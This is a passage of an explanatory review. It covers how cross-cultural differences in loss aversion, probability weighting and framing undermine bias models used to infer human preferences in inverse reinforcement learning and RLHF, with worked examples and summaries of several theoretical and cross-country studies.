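# Cross-cultural variation in choice anomalies as a problem for learning human preferences

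## How systems infer preferences from biased choices

Preference inference means estimating what people value from what they choose. Recommender systems infer preferences from clicks and purchases, some robots from demonstrations, and developers of language models from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Choices are imperfect evidence of values because people depart from the standard theory of rational choice in regular ways, called choice anomalies. For example, people turn down bets that would make them money on average, pay more for long-shot bets than those bets return on average, and choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. Psychologists and economists took most of the classic measurements of these anomalies from students in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Designers of learning systems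 sometimes use those measurements to correct for the anomalies. Whether this is safe for people elsewhere depends on how much the anomalies vary across cultures and how the correction affects the inferred preferences.

### One refusal, two reasons

A coin flip pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Maria refuses it because her rent is due on Friday and she would lose her flat if she had $100 less. Tomas has savings, so losing $100 wouldn't affect his month, and he often wishes afterwards that he had taken bets like this one. He still refuses it, because at the moment of choosing the possible loss weighs on him more than the possible win.

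A system that observes only the refusals cannot tell Maria and Tomas apart. Let L stand for how bad it is to lose the $100, measured in dollars won. If the system assumes that people choose whatever is best for them, a refusal implies that L is at least 150, which is about right for Maria but far too high for Tomas. If it assumes that people count losses 2.25 times over when they choose, a refusal implies only that 2.25 × L is at least 150. L could then be as low as 67, so the ordinary value of 100 also fits. This second assumption suits Tomas, but an automated financial adviser that applied it to Maria might steer her into bets that could lose her the house she lives in.

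Maria's case is not contrived. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) analyses an agent that makes a series of risky decisions, values each extra unit of money equally, and faces a point of irreversible ruin. Acting optimally is enough to make this agent look loss-averse, and its apparent weight on losses changes with the payoffs on offer. This shows that the risk of ruin can produce the pattern, but not how much of real people's loss aversion comes from it.

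A bias model is an assumed rule for how a person's preferences produce choices, including mistaken ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no learner can infer preferences without one. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns R into the behaviour p(R). Some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function, because one can always pick the planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine that acts on its guess about R cannot rule out a shortfall in reward at least half as large as the worst possible one.

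Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for this sort of underdetermination, fails here because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A person might want nothing and merely act, might be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, or might be perfectly irrational and want the reverse. Each account follows from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, whereas a sensible account of human wants and weaknesses takes much more. They conclude that the learner needs a normative assumption that observation cannot supply. They add that people must share such assumptions, since they constantly judge one another irrational and often agree about it. This is a fair point about people who know each other's circumstances, but it doesn't establish that people in Lagos and Palo Alto share the same assumptions.

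A learner with a model of a person's biases can infer preferences that differ from what a plain count of choices would suggest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated someone who passes a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and ends up at the donut chain on two trips out of three. A learner that assumed consistent planning concluded that the person preferred donuts and treated the other trip as noise. Their own learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which nearby rewards get disproportionate weight, and put the probability that the person preferred the café at only 0.59. That probability rose when the learner assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy choosers. When 120 people judged similar walks, they also favoured temptation as the explanation, but they had already seen the walker head for the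 café on earlier days.

### From comparisons to rewards

Reward inference is the estimation of the values behind observed choices, given a bias model. Its oldest form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function behind observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three bias models. In the first, the person chooses optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely. In the third, causal entropy maximisation, behaviour is as random as its observed success allows. All three describe optimal choice, with or without noise, and none has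 a term for a systematic anomaly.

Learning from pairwise comparisons asks less of people, who need not be able to perform a task in order to recognise it done well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors marked the clip they preferred, and a neural network learned a reward that would account for the marks. The rule that linked reward to preference goes back to Bradley and Terry's statistical work of 1952. In a common notation it reads:

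P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and the rationality parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the option they value more. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting step as logistic regression on reward differences and treats the fitted reward as a proxy with no absolute scale.

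When A is worth one unit more than B, a person with β = 3 picks A about 95 per cent of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73 per cent, and a person with β = 0.2 only 55 per cent. The figure falls to 50 per cent at β = 0, and no positive β brings it below that. If an anomaly leads most people to pick the option they value less, the formula cannot describe their choices. A learner that uses it will infer that they value that option more, and more data will strengthen the mistaken inference.

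The formula contains β and the reward gap only as a product, so halving β and doubling the gap leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A learner that assigns everyone the same β will therefore mistake people who choose inconsistently for people with weak preferences.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats departures from the reward as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a particular direction. Christiano and colleagues had already relaxed the model slightly by assuming that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the comparison, but this allows only for random errors such as lapses of attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of how rewarding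 every action is. Someone still learning what they like therefore does not fit the model, even if they have no biases.

### Loss aversion, probability weighting and framing

Laboratory researchers have long studied the three anomalies that matter most here. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff hypothetical problems and showed that their answers violated the standard theory. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured several of these violations more closely, and their data provide convenient examples.

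Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The median participant in the 1992 experiment would accept a bet with an even chance of winning or losing only if the prize was at least $202 against a possible loss of $100.

Probability weighting means treating stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. In one experiment, the median participant valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average return of $5, but valued a 95 per cent chance of the same prize at only $78, below its average return of $95.

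A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Suppose someone receives $50 and must choose between keeping $20 of it for certain and taking a gamble, with a 40 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 60 per cent chance of keeping nothing. People tend to choose the gamble more often when the certain option is described as "lose $30" than when it is described as "keep $20".

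Prospect theory joins these anomalies in one formula. For a gamble that brings a gain x with probability p and otherwise a loss y, its value to the chooser is:

V = w⁺(p) · v(x) + w⁻(1 − p) · v(−y)

The value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present situation:

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(−y) = −λ · y^α for a loss

The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 1 gains and losses count equally, and at λ = 2 losses count double. An exponent α below 1 makes each further dollar matter a little less than the one before. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) set α to 1 for most of their analysis because the stakes in their experiments were modest and the curvature of v is hard to distinguish from probability weighting in noisy data.

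The weighting function w replaces each stated probability with the weight it receives in the decision. l'Haridon and Vieider use a form due to Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−δ · (−ln p)^γ)

The exponent γ measures likelihood sensitivity. When γ and δ both equal 1, w(p) is simply p. Lowering γ to 0.65 turns a probability of 0.05 into a weight of 0.13 and a probability of 0.95 into 0.87. The curve is then steep at both ends and flat in between, so a shift from 40 to 50 per cent has little effect on the weight. The parameter δ sets the elevation of the curve. With γ at 0.65, raising δ from 1 to 1.2 lowers the weight of an even chance from 0.45 to 0.39, which makes a person more cautious about gains at every probability. *The weight of uncertain events* (Pachur and Hertwig, 2019) draws the same distinction between sensitivity and elevation with a different equation. The distinction matters for comparisons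 between populations because two groups can respond equally weakly to changes in probability and still differ in how much risk they accept. Gains and losses may each have their own γ and δ.

Framing affects choices through the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that people first represent a problem as gains and losses and then value it, and they acknowledged that no formal theory of the first step existed. A learner that uses the formula therefore needs prior information about whether the person saw the $20 as a gain or the missing $30 as a loss.

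Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, add prospect theory to the comparison formula. They keep the logistic rule but replace r(A) and r(B) with prospect-theory values computed from the reward, so the model separates what the person wants from the effects of loss aversion and probability weighting on what the person picks. Their robot moves among pedestrians, and each of its actions has a range of possible results, from smooth progress to a collision. Without the prospect-theory terms, a learner could only represent a strong dislike of rare collisions as part of the reward. The experiments used simulated users, and for one group Tung and colleagues took the parameters from the 1992 study, including λ = 2.25.

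### Where 2.25 comes from

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, 12 men and 13 women, none with special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions and received $25 regardless of their choices. The students compared 56 gambles with lists of sure amounts; half of the gambles involved only gains and half only losses. These gambles can't be used to estimate the loss-aversion parameter λ, which multiplies both sides of a choice between losses and cancels out. The evidence on loss aversion came from eight additional problems, six of which mixed gains with losses.

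Tversky and Kahneman fitted each student separately and found a median λ of 2.25 and a median α of 0.88. For weighting, they used a curve with a single parameter, w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With only one parameter, the curve's sensitivity and elevation cannot vary independently. The γ values also apply only to this curve, but Tung and colleagues use them in Prelec's. Benchmark values are often misapplied like this, though the error here is small, because an even chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.42.

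These values reproduce the framing example. In the "keep" version, the sure $20 scores 14.0 and the gamble 11.6. In the "lose" version, the sure loss scores −44.9 and the gamble −36.4, so the preference flips. The values fit loss aversion less well. Someone with exactly the median parameters would demand about $274 to risk $100 on a coin flip, well above the $202 that the median student asked for. The prediction depends on the exponent and the two weighting curves as well as λ, so "λ = 2.25" does not mean that people want gains a little over twice their losses. Combining λ from one study with the rest of the formula from another changes the prediction.

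Tversky and Kahneman considered it problematic to estimate such a complex model, and they focused their analysis mainly on the qualitative pattern. They also suspected that the decision weights would change with the wording and spacing of the options. They proposed the theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", which leaves open whether a loss-averse choice is a mistake that a machine should correct. Later meta-analyses have generally found lower averages for λ, but 2.25 is still the usual default.

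### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers who call loss aversion or probability weighting universal may mean that the anomaly exists everywhere, that its size is the same everywhere, or that the same correction works for everyone. L'Haridon and Vieider separate the first two claims by distinguishing prospect theory's mathematical framework from "strong" interpretations, which also include typical parameter values.

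Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern that the theory predicts. They avoided risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and sought it when gains were unlikely or losses likely. The strength of the pattern varied a good deal. When the chance of a gain was small, most students took the risky option in more than 80 per cent of their choices, but one did so in only 16 per cent. Part of that variation is noise, since the same student's valuations of the same gamble on different days correlated at only 0.55.

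Tversky and Kahneman cite an early experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their monthly income and still valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its average return. This is evidence that the tendency to overvalue small chances exists there too. The Beijing students' valuations were higher overall than those of the Californian students, but the task may explain some of the difference. Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which are generally higher than values inferred from choices, and Canadian students given the same task also showed little caution about likely gains. Researchers need to use the same task in every place to compare the size of the anomaly.

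A fixed correction, meaning a bias model with the same form and parameter values for everybody, can fail even if the bias exists everywhere. Whether it works also depends less on the size of the bias than it might seem. Suppose, leaving weighting and curvature aside, that λ is 1.8 in one country and 2.25 in another. People in both will refuse a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, so a single correction predicts their choices equally well. If the prize rises to $200, people in the first country will accept and people in the second will still refuse. A fixed correction can also fail when λ is the same. Maria and Tomas could both give answers that imply λ = 2.25, but a system that discounted her fear of losing as it discounted his would serve only one of them. An experiment that records only choices can show that their λ is the same, but learning that they need different corrections requires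 finding out about the rent.

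## What a wrong bias model does to inferred preferences

### The price of half an hour

Elena is just willing to give up 30 minutes of free time for €20. She would refuse €19 and accept €21. She feels the money as a gain and the half hour as a loss, so the half hour counts in her decision as λ times its ordinary value v. At €20 the two sides balance:

20 = λ · v, and therefore v = 20 / λ

If her λ is 1.2, the half hour is worth €16.67 to her. A learner that assumes the textbook value of 2.25 infers €8.89 from the same €20. In general, the learner sees an asking price equal to the true value times the true λ, and divides it by the λ it assumes:

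inferred value = true value × (true λ ÷ assumed λ)

For Elena the ratio is 0.53, so the learner estimates the value of her time at little more than half its true value. More observations would estimate her €20 asking price more precisely, but they wouldn't correct this error, because the learner would still divide that price by 2.25.

A learner that made no correction would in effect assume λ = 1 and infer €20, which is 20 per cent too high. The corrected figure is 47 per cent too low, so in Elena's case the correction produces a larger error than ignoring the bias would.

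The break-even point is easiest to find on a log scale, where doubling a value and halving it count as equally bad errors. The error is ln λ without a correction, and the distance between ln λ and ln 2.25 with one. These are equal when ln λ is half of ln 2.25, or λ = √2.25 = 1.5, so assuming 2.25 is better than no correction only if the true λ is above 1.5.

| True λ | True value of the half hour | Error with no correction (€20) | Error when assuming 2.25 (€8.89) |
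|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | €16.67 | 1.20 times too high | 1.88 times too low |
| 1.5 | €13.33 | 1.50 times too high | 1.50 times too low |
| 1.8 | €11.11 | 1.80 times too high | 1.25 times too low |
| 2.25 | €8.89 | 2.25 times too high | none |

For any assumed λ, the threshold is its square root, so a milder correction of 1.5 would help people whose λ is above 1.22. These thresholds depend on measuring error on a log scale. If error is measured in euros instead, the threshold for an assumed λ of 2.25 falls to 1.38, because overstating a value by some factor produces a larger error in euros than understating it by the same factor.

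Suppose an assistant is allowed to spend Elena's money on deliveries that save her half an hour. It decides wrongly whenever the fee lies between the true value of that half hour and the inferred one. With the correction, it turns down worthwhile deliveries that cost between €8.89 and €16.67. Without the correction, it buys deliveries at €16.67 to €20 that aren't worth the fee. A wrong λ distorts trade-offs between losses and gains, but the assistant wouldn't make this mistake if it only had to compare the half hour with something else Elena would feel as a loss, such as her seat on the train, because the same factor shrinks both.

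These calculations assume that loss aversion is an error. The half hour is worth €16.67 to Elena only if she would rather not give losses extra weight. If she would endorse that weight on reflection, as Maria would endorse her own refusal to risk the rent, then the half hour is worth €20, and assuming any λ above 1 makes the learner's estimate less accurate.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

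Elena's asking price fits a λ of 1.2 and a value of €16.67 as well as it fits a λ of 2.25 and a value of €8.89. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is the general form of this problem. One absurd explanation it allows is that a person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do. This explanation is easy to construct by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to every other action, and assuming that the person always chooses the largest immediate reward.

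A preference for simplicity does not rule out such explanations, because any full explanation of Elena's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and the absurd ones are barely longer than that description. A preference for simplicity cannot even distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite, in which Elena hates both money and free time and reliably picks whatever she hates more. This version only adds two minus signs, one in front of everything she wants and one in front of how she plans, so it is almost the same length.

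Part of this argument is unproven. The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed test of reasonableness. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is long. They argue that a complete account of a person would have to include the size of each bias's effect. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

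Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about rationality vary between cultures. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore partly reflects the culture of the person making it. A developer who treats €3.33 of Elena's €20 as error is making such a judgement, and Elena's neighbours might disagree.

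Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player, Alice, to illustrate the kind of normative assumption that a learner needs. Alice calls a bet when she could have folded. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and think, from his confident play, that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could see that she based her calculation on the cards would conclude that she wanted the money, but only by assuming that the quantities in her head mean what they appear to mean.

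A more practical assumption, in Elena's case, is that a euro lost is worth exactly as much to her as a euro gained. A developer who accepts this can estimate her λ by offering her coin flips. If she is indifferent between refusing and accepting a flip that wins €12 or loses €10, her λ is 1.2, leaving aside probability weighting and the curvature of the value function. Dividing €20 by 1.2 then gives the value of the half hour, provided her λ is the same for time as for money.

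### When a small error stays small

Coin flips give only an estimate of λ, so we need to know how accurate that estimate must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. Both concern how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, given the gap between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it. The paper measures that gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

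In the worst case, a bias model that is only slightly wrong can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any bias model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible squared error. In their illustration, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on which end of the range they like. This person follows the standard noisy model, except that if they have an extreme liking for the low end, they become a billion times likelier to pick numbers in a tiny interval around one particular value. If a learner observes that value and its model omits the exception, it treats the choice as ordinary evidence. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the exception hardly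 changes the person's overall behaviour.

The construction works by placing the bias at precisely the actions that the learner has recorded, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their encouraging theorem excludes it with a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some minimum amount c. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches back as the reward of chocolate rises. Under this condition, and if a single reward fits the data best, then:

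expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between person and model

Elena's case meets the condition. Suppose she accepts an offer of m euros with probability logistic(β(m − λv)). The log-probability of each answer is a concave function of v, and its curvature stays above some minimum as long as the offers and values stay within a fixed range. A small error in λ has little effect on the inferred value here. Assuming 1.3 instead of 1.2 gives €15.38 instead of €16.67, but the difference between 1.2 and 2.25 is not a small error.

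A bound of this kind can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive one for the divergence that results from misjudging how much a person discounts the future. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.98 for each step of delay, but the learner assumes 0.99. With four possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, the bound allows a divergence of up to 400, which rules out almost nothing.

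The experiments are more reassuring than that figure. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing small grids towards a goal of unknown value, with lava to avoid and a lesser reward along the way. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a second set of experiments, simulated pilots landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others had too little practice. In both settings the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, with no sign of the sudden failures that are possible in the worst case.

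In a test on real behaviour, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then shifted the learner's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. As they did so, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved. This is useful evidence that the worst case is rare, but it tells us little about differences between people because the test combined the ten players into one model. None of the experiments involved loss aversion.

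### Guarantees that fail for any error at all

Skalse and Abate (2023) reached much harsher conclusions about the same problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They required the learned reward to rank all policies, meaning complete plans of action, in the same order as the true reward. Boltzmann rationality still meets this standard if the value of β is wrong, but not if there is any other error. A wrong β multiplies every reward by the same number, which preserves the order, but a wrong λ multiplies only the losses, so it can change the order.

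Skalse and Abate also tried a weaker standard, under which the inferred preferences only have to identify the best policies correctly. Boltzmann rationality then works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. Elena fails even this test, because she will usually refuse €18 for a half hour worth €16.67. The assumption that people choose perfectly did worst, since it allowed no error under either standard.

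These criteria are all-or-nothing, so they count even a trivial mistake as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore introduced a graded measure. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The results hardly improved under this measure. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly wrong, none of the usual bias models can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

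A small example shows why the result holds for discounting. A traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at an inn on the way. Suppose the learner models the traveller as multiplying a reward's value by 0.95 for each step of delay. Add a bonus of 950 for reaching the inn and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Under this model the two cancel, because 1,000 × 0.95 is 950, so whether the traveller's reward includes them cannot be inferred from the traveller's choices. If the true discount factor is 0.94, the penalty is worth only 940 at the inn, and the bonus and penalty together make the stop worth 10 more. Scaling them up increases this difference without limit, so a small error in the discount factor can hide an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

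In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences, for any bias model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. For example, someone who slightly likes a thing behaves almost identically to someone who slightly dislikes it. They concede that mistakes about such weak preferences are not very worrying by themselves, but prove that excluding weak preferences does not remove the problem.

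The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound an average error under conditions that rule out the worst cases, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, which a single counterexample can defeat. They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters, which is small for a faint liking and a faint dislike, whereas Skalse and Abate's measure puts the two as far apart as possible. Finally, Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which excludes the traveller's hidden bonus because that example depends on many rewards fitting equally well.

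Which result applies depends largely on how much freedom the learner has in choosing a reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments had one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad, and so does Elena's half hour. Such settings have no equivalent of a bonus and a charge that cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is not excluded. A neural network that can assign any reward to any sequence of events is much closer to the situation they worry about.

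Their exact conditions also help to show whether Boltzmann rationality tolerates loss aversion. It tolerates a bias precisely when the biased person acts like an unbiased one whose reward ranks policies in nearly the same order as the biased person's own. Elena acts like an unbiased person who values the half hour at €20. Whether that person's reward ranks policies in nearly the same order as Elena's depends on how many of her choices are close calls between a gain and a loss.

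*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines these results with an account of which rewards remain indistinguishable even when the bias model is correct. Skalse and Abate expect every bias model to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The 2026 work on agents that face ruin and on people who are still learning what they like adds to the ways a model can be wrong, since a learner with an accurate average λ could misinterpret the choices of both.

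### Learning the bias from data

If assuming a bias is risky, an obvious alternative is to estimate it along with the preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that such a network needs additional assumptions, which Shah and colleagues supplied explicitly.

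All their methods assume that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb in different domains. The assumption is also not enough, because the network could still infer the reverse of what the person wants, along with a planner that minimises it. One of their methods therefore adds tasks where the person's rewards are already known. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards in the others, much as the coin flips were used to calibrate Elena's λ. The other method, which has no known rewards, assumes that people are close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

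Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve kinds of simulated walker in 14-by-14 grids. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby temptations or looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Half of the twelve kinds also chose noisily. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred preferences, as a percentage of the maximum.

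| Walker | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, start near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Gives in to temptation, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Overconfident, not noisy | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, though not for every walker. When Shah and colleagues left out the starting point from the method that doesn't use known rewards, its average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6.

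The gains came with a loss of accuracy, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. For walkers who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1, while the learned planners stayed below 90. The exact algorithm also beat the learned planners for every biased walker who did not choose noisily, even though it had no model of their biases. It could fail completely with noisy walkers, and scored 8.7 on those whose only flaw was noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, learners need a middle way between relying on data alone and relying on known human biases. Their figures reflect the differentiable planners of 2019, so the loss from approximation may well be smaller now, but better planners would not remove the need for the assumptions.

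In every experiment, the data came from walkers who all had the same bias. A developer who pools data from many people to learn one planner has to assume that the bias is constant across people as well as tasks, and the experiments don't support the assumption about people.

### When a bias carries information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a bias can make preferences easier to infer, provided that the learner models it correctly. In their example, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, so a learner can't infer that preference from the merge. Among drivers who plan only a short way ahead, one who cares about speed tries to overtake and ends up off the road, while one who doesn't simply merges. In a simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a learner gained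 almost no information about preferences from drivers who looked seven steps ahead, but about half of the maximum possible from drivers who looked only three steps ahead.

Noise can help in the same way. A perfectly consistent person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, whether the preference is strong or slight. A Boltzmann-rational person picks tea 95 per cent of the time if the preference is strong and 55 per cent if it is slight, so an observer can infer its strength from how often they pick tea. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks an observer can identify the reward completely from such noisy choices but learn nothing about it from perfect ones.

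Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated tasks. For every kind except loss aversion, at least one setting made inference better than it was with a perfectly rational person. Elena's example is consistent with this result. Her loss aversion raises her asking price from €16.67 to €20, and a learner that knows her λ can reverse the change, which leaves it with the same information that an unbiased Elena would have given. The reason to model loss aversion correctly is therefore to avoid harm.

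When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat people's systematic biases as random noise, it sometimes inferred their preferences less accurately than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward because a larger one was too far away for them to plan for, and the learner would infer that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

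Chan and colleagues also report that a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise alone. A standard correction of 2.25 would not help everybody, though, because assuming the wrong strength is worse than assuming no bias for someone like Elena, as the √λ threshold shows. All of these results come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that, with real people, an experimenter would first have to find out what the participants truly want, and could not do so without already assuming a bias model.

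### One bias model for two populations

Jonas lives in another country and also asks for €20 to give up half an hour. His λ is 2.25, so his half hour is worth €8.89. A learner that assumes 2.25 for everyone values Jonas's time correctly but infers that Elena's is worth the same, when it is worth nearly twice as much.

The error can also run the other way. If both of them valued the half hour at €10, Elena would ask for €12 and Jonas for €22.50, and the learner would conclude that Jonas cares nearly twice as much about his free time. It would be reading a difference in bias as a difference in preference. Choosing a better common λ does not help, because whatever value the learner assumes cancels out when it compares the two:

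inferred value for Elena ÷ inferred value for Jonas = (her true value ÷ his true value) × (her λ ÷ his λ)

Suppose that Elena and Jonas are typical of their countries, and that developers set the common λ from coin flips offered to users in both. If they average the individual estimates on a log scale and nine users in ten come from Jonas's country, the common λ is 2.11. The learner then overstates the value of time by 6 per cent in his country and understates it by 43 per cent in hers. With equal numbers of users, the common λ would be 1.64, and the learner would overstate the value of time by 37 per cent in his country and understate it by 27 per cent in hers. A shared correction therefore works best for the population that supplied most of the data. The size of these errors in practice depends on how much λ differs between countries.

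Checking the learner's predictions may not expose the mistake. A reward model with access to users' language or location can predict both groups' choices perfectly by wrongly attributing a higher value of time to people in Jonas's country. The error would matter once somebody used the inferred values to decide whose time to save, for instance when ordering a queue.

A learner that fits a single reward to everyone makes a different mistake, treating disagreement between two groups of decisive people as indecision. If the half hour is worth €10 to all users, then Elena's compatriots accept any offer between €12 and €22.50 and Jonas's refuse it. If the two groups are the same size, half of all users accept €13, and the same half accept €22. A learner that models one typical user will fit a low β to these choices, as if that user could hardly tell a bad offer from a good one.

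When β differs between people, assuming the same β for everyone distorts comparisons between them, even though a wrong β leaves each person's own ranking intact. If one population answers more consistently than another, perhaps because the questions are in its first language, a system that adds up the inferred preferences will give the more consistent population more influence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning in general does not specify whose reward to learn, or how to combine the values of different people.

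The formula for comparing Elena with Jonas points to the remedy, which is to let λ differ between groups, or between individuals through methods such as partial pooling. To do this, developers need tasks in each population for which they already know what the outcomes are worth to people. Coin flips for money work only if losing €10 has no consequences for people beyond the lost money. Where many people are in Maria's position, their refusals will raise the estimate of λ, and the learner will treat a real need as a bias and discount it.

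## Experiments on risk and loss run in many countries

Researchers have presented similar gambles to people in dozens of countries to find out how much populations differ. They agree that the main anomalies appear nearly everywhere, but disagree about why the sizes vary. Much of the detailed evidence on size comes from one experiment, which measured loss aversion and probability weighting separately in 30 countries and paid people for their choices.

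### The 1979 problems, forty years on

Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They kept the payoffs hypothetical and rescaled the amounts to typical household incomes in each country. With all countries pooled, 16 of the 17 problems gave the same result as in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky had argued mainly from contrasts between pairs of problems, such as the same gamble stated first in gains and then in losses, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated.

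The exception compared a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65 per cent of people chose the 20 per cent chance when the amounts were gains, and 42 per cent chose it when they were losses. The new respondents split almost evenly in both cases, so as a group they had no clear preference that could reverse between gains and losses.

Across all combinations of problem and country, 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than the original ones, and 81 per cent replicated, meaning that they were statistically significant in the original direction. The replication rate varied more by problem, from 15 to 100 per cent, than by country, from 69 per cent in Chile to 94 per cent in the highest-scoring countries. However, the sample was not very diverse. Fourteen of the 19 countries were European, none was in Africa or South Asia, and two thirds of the respondents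 had been to university.

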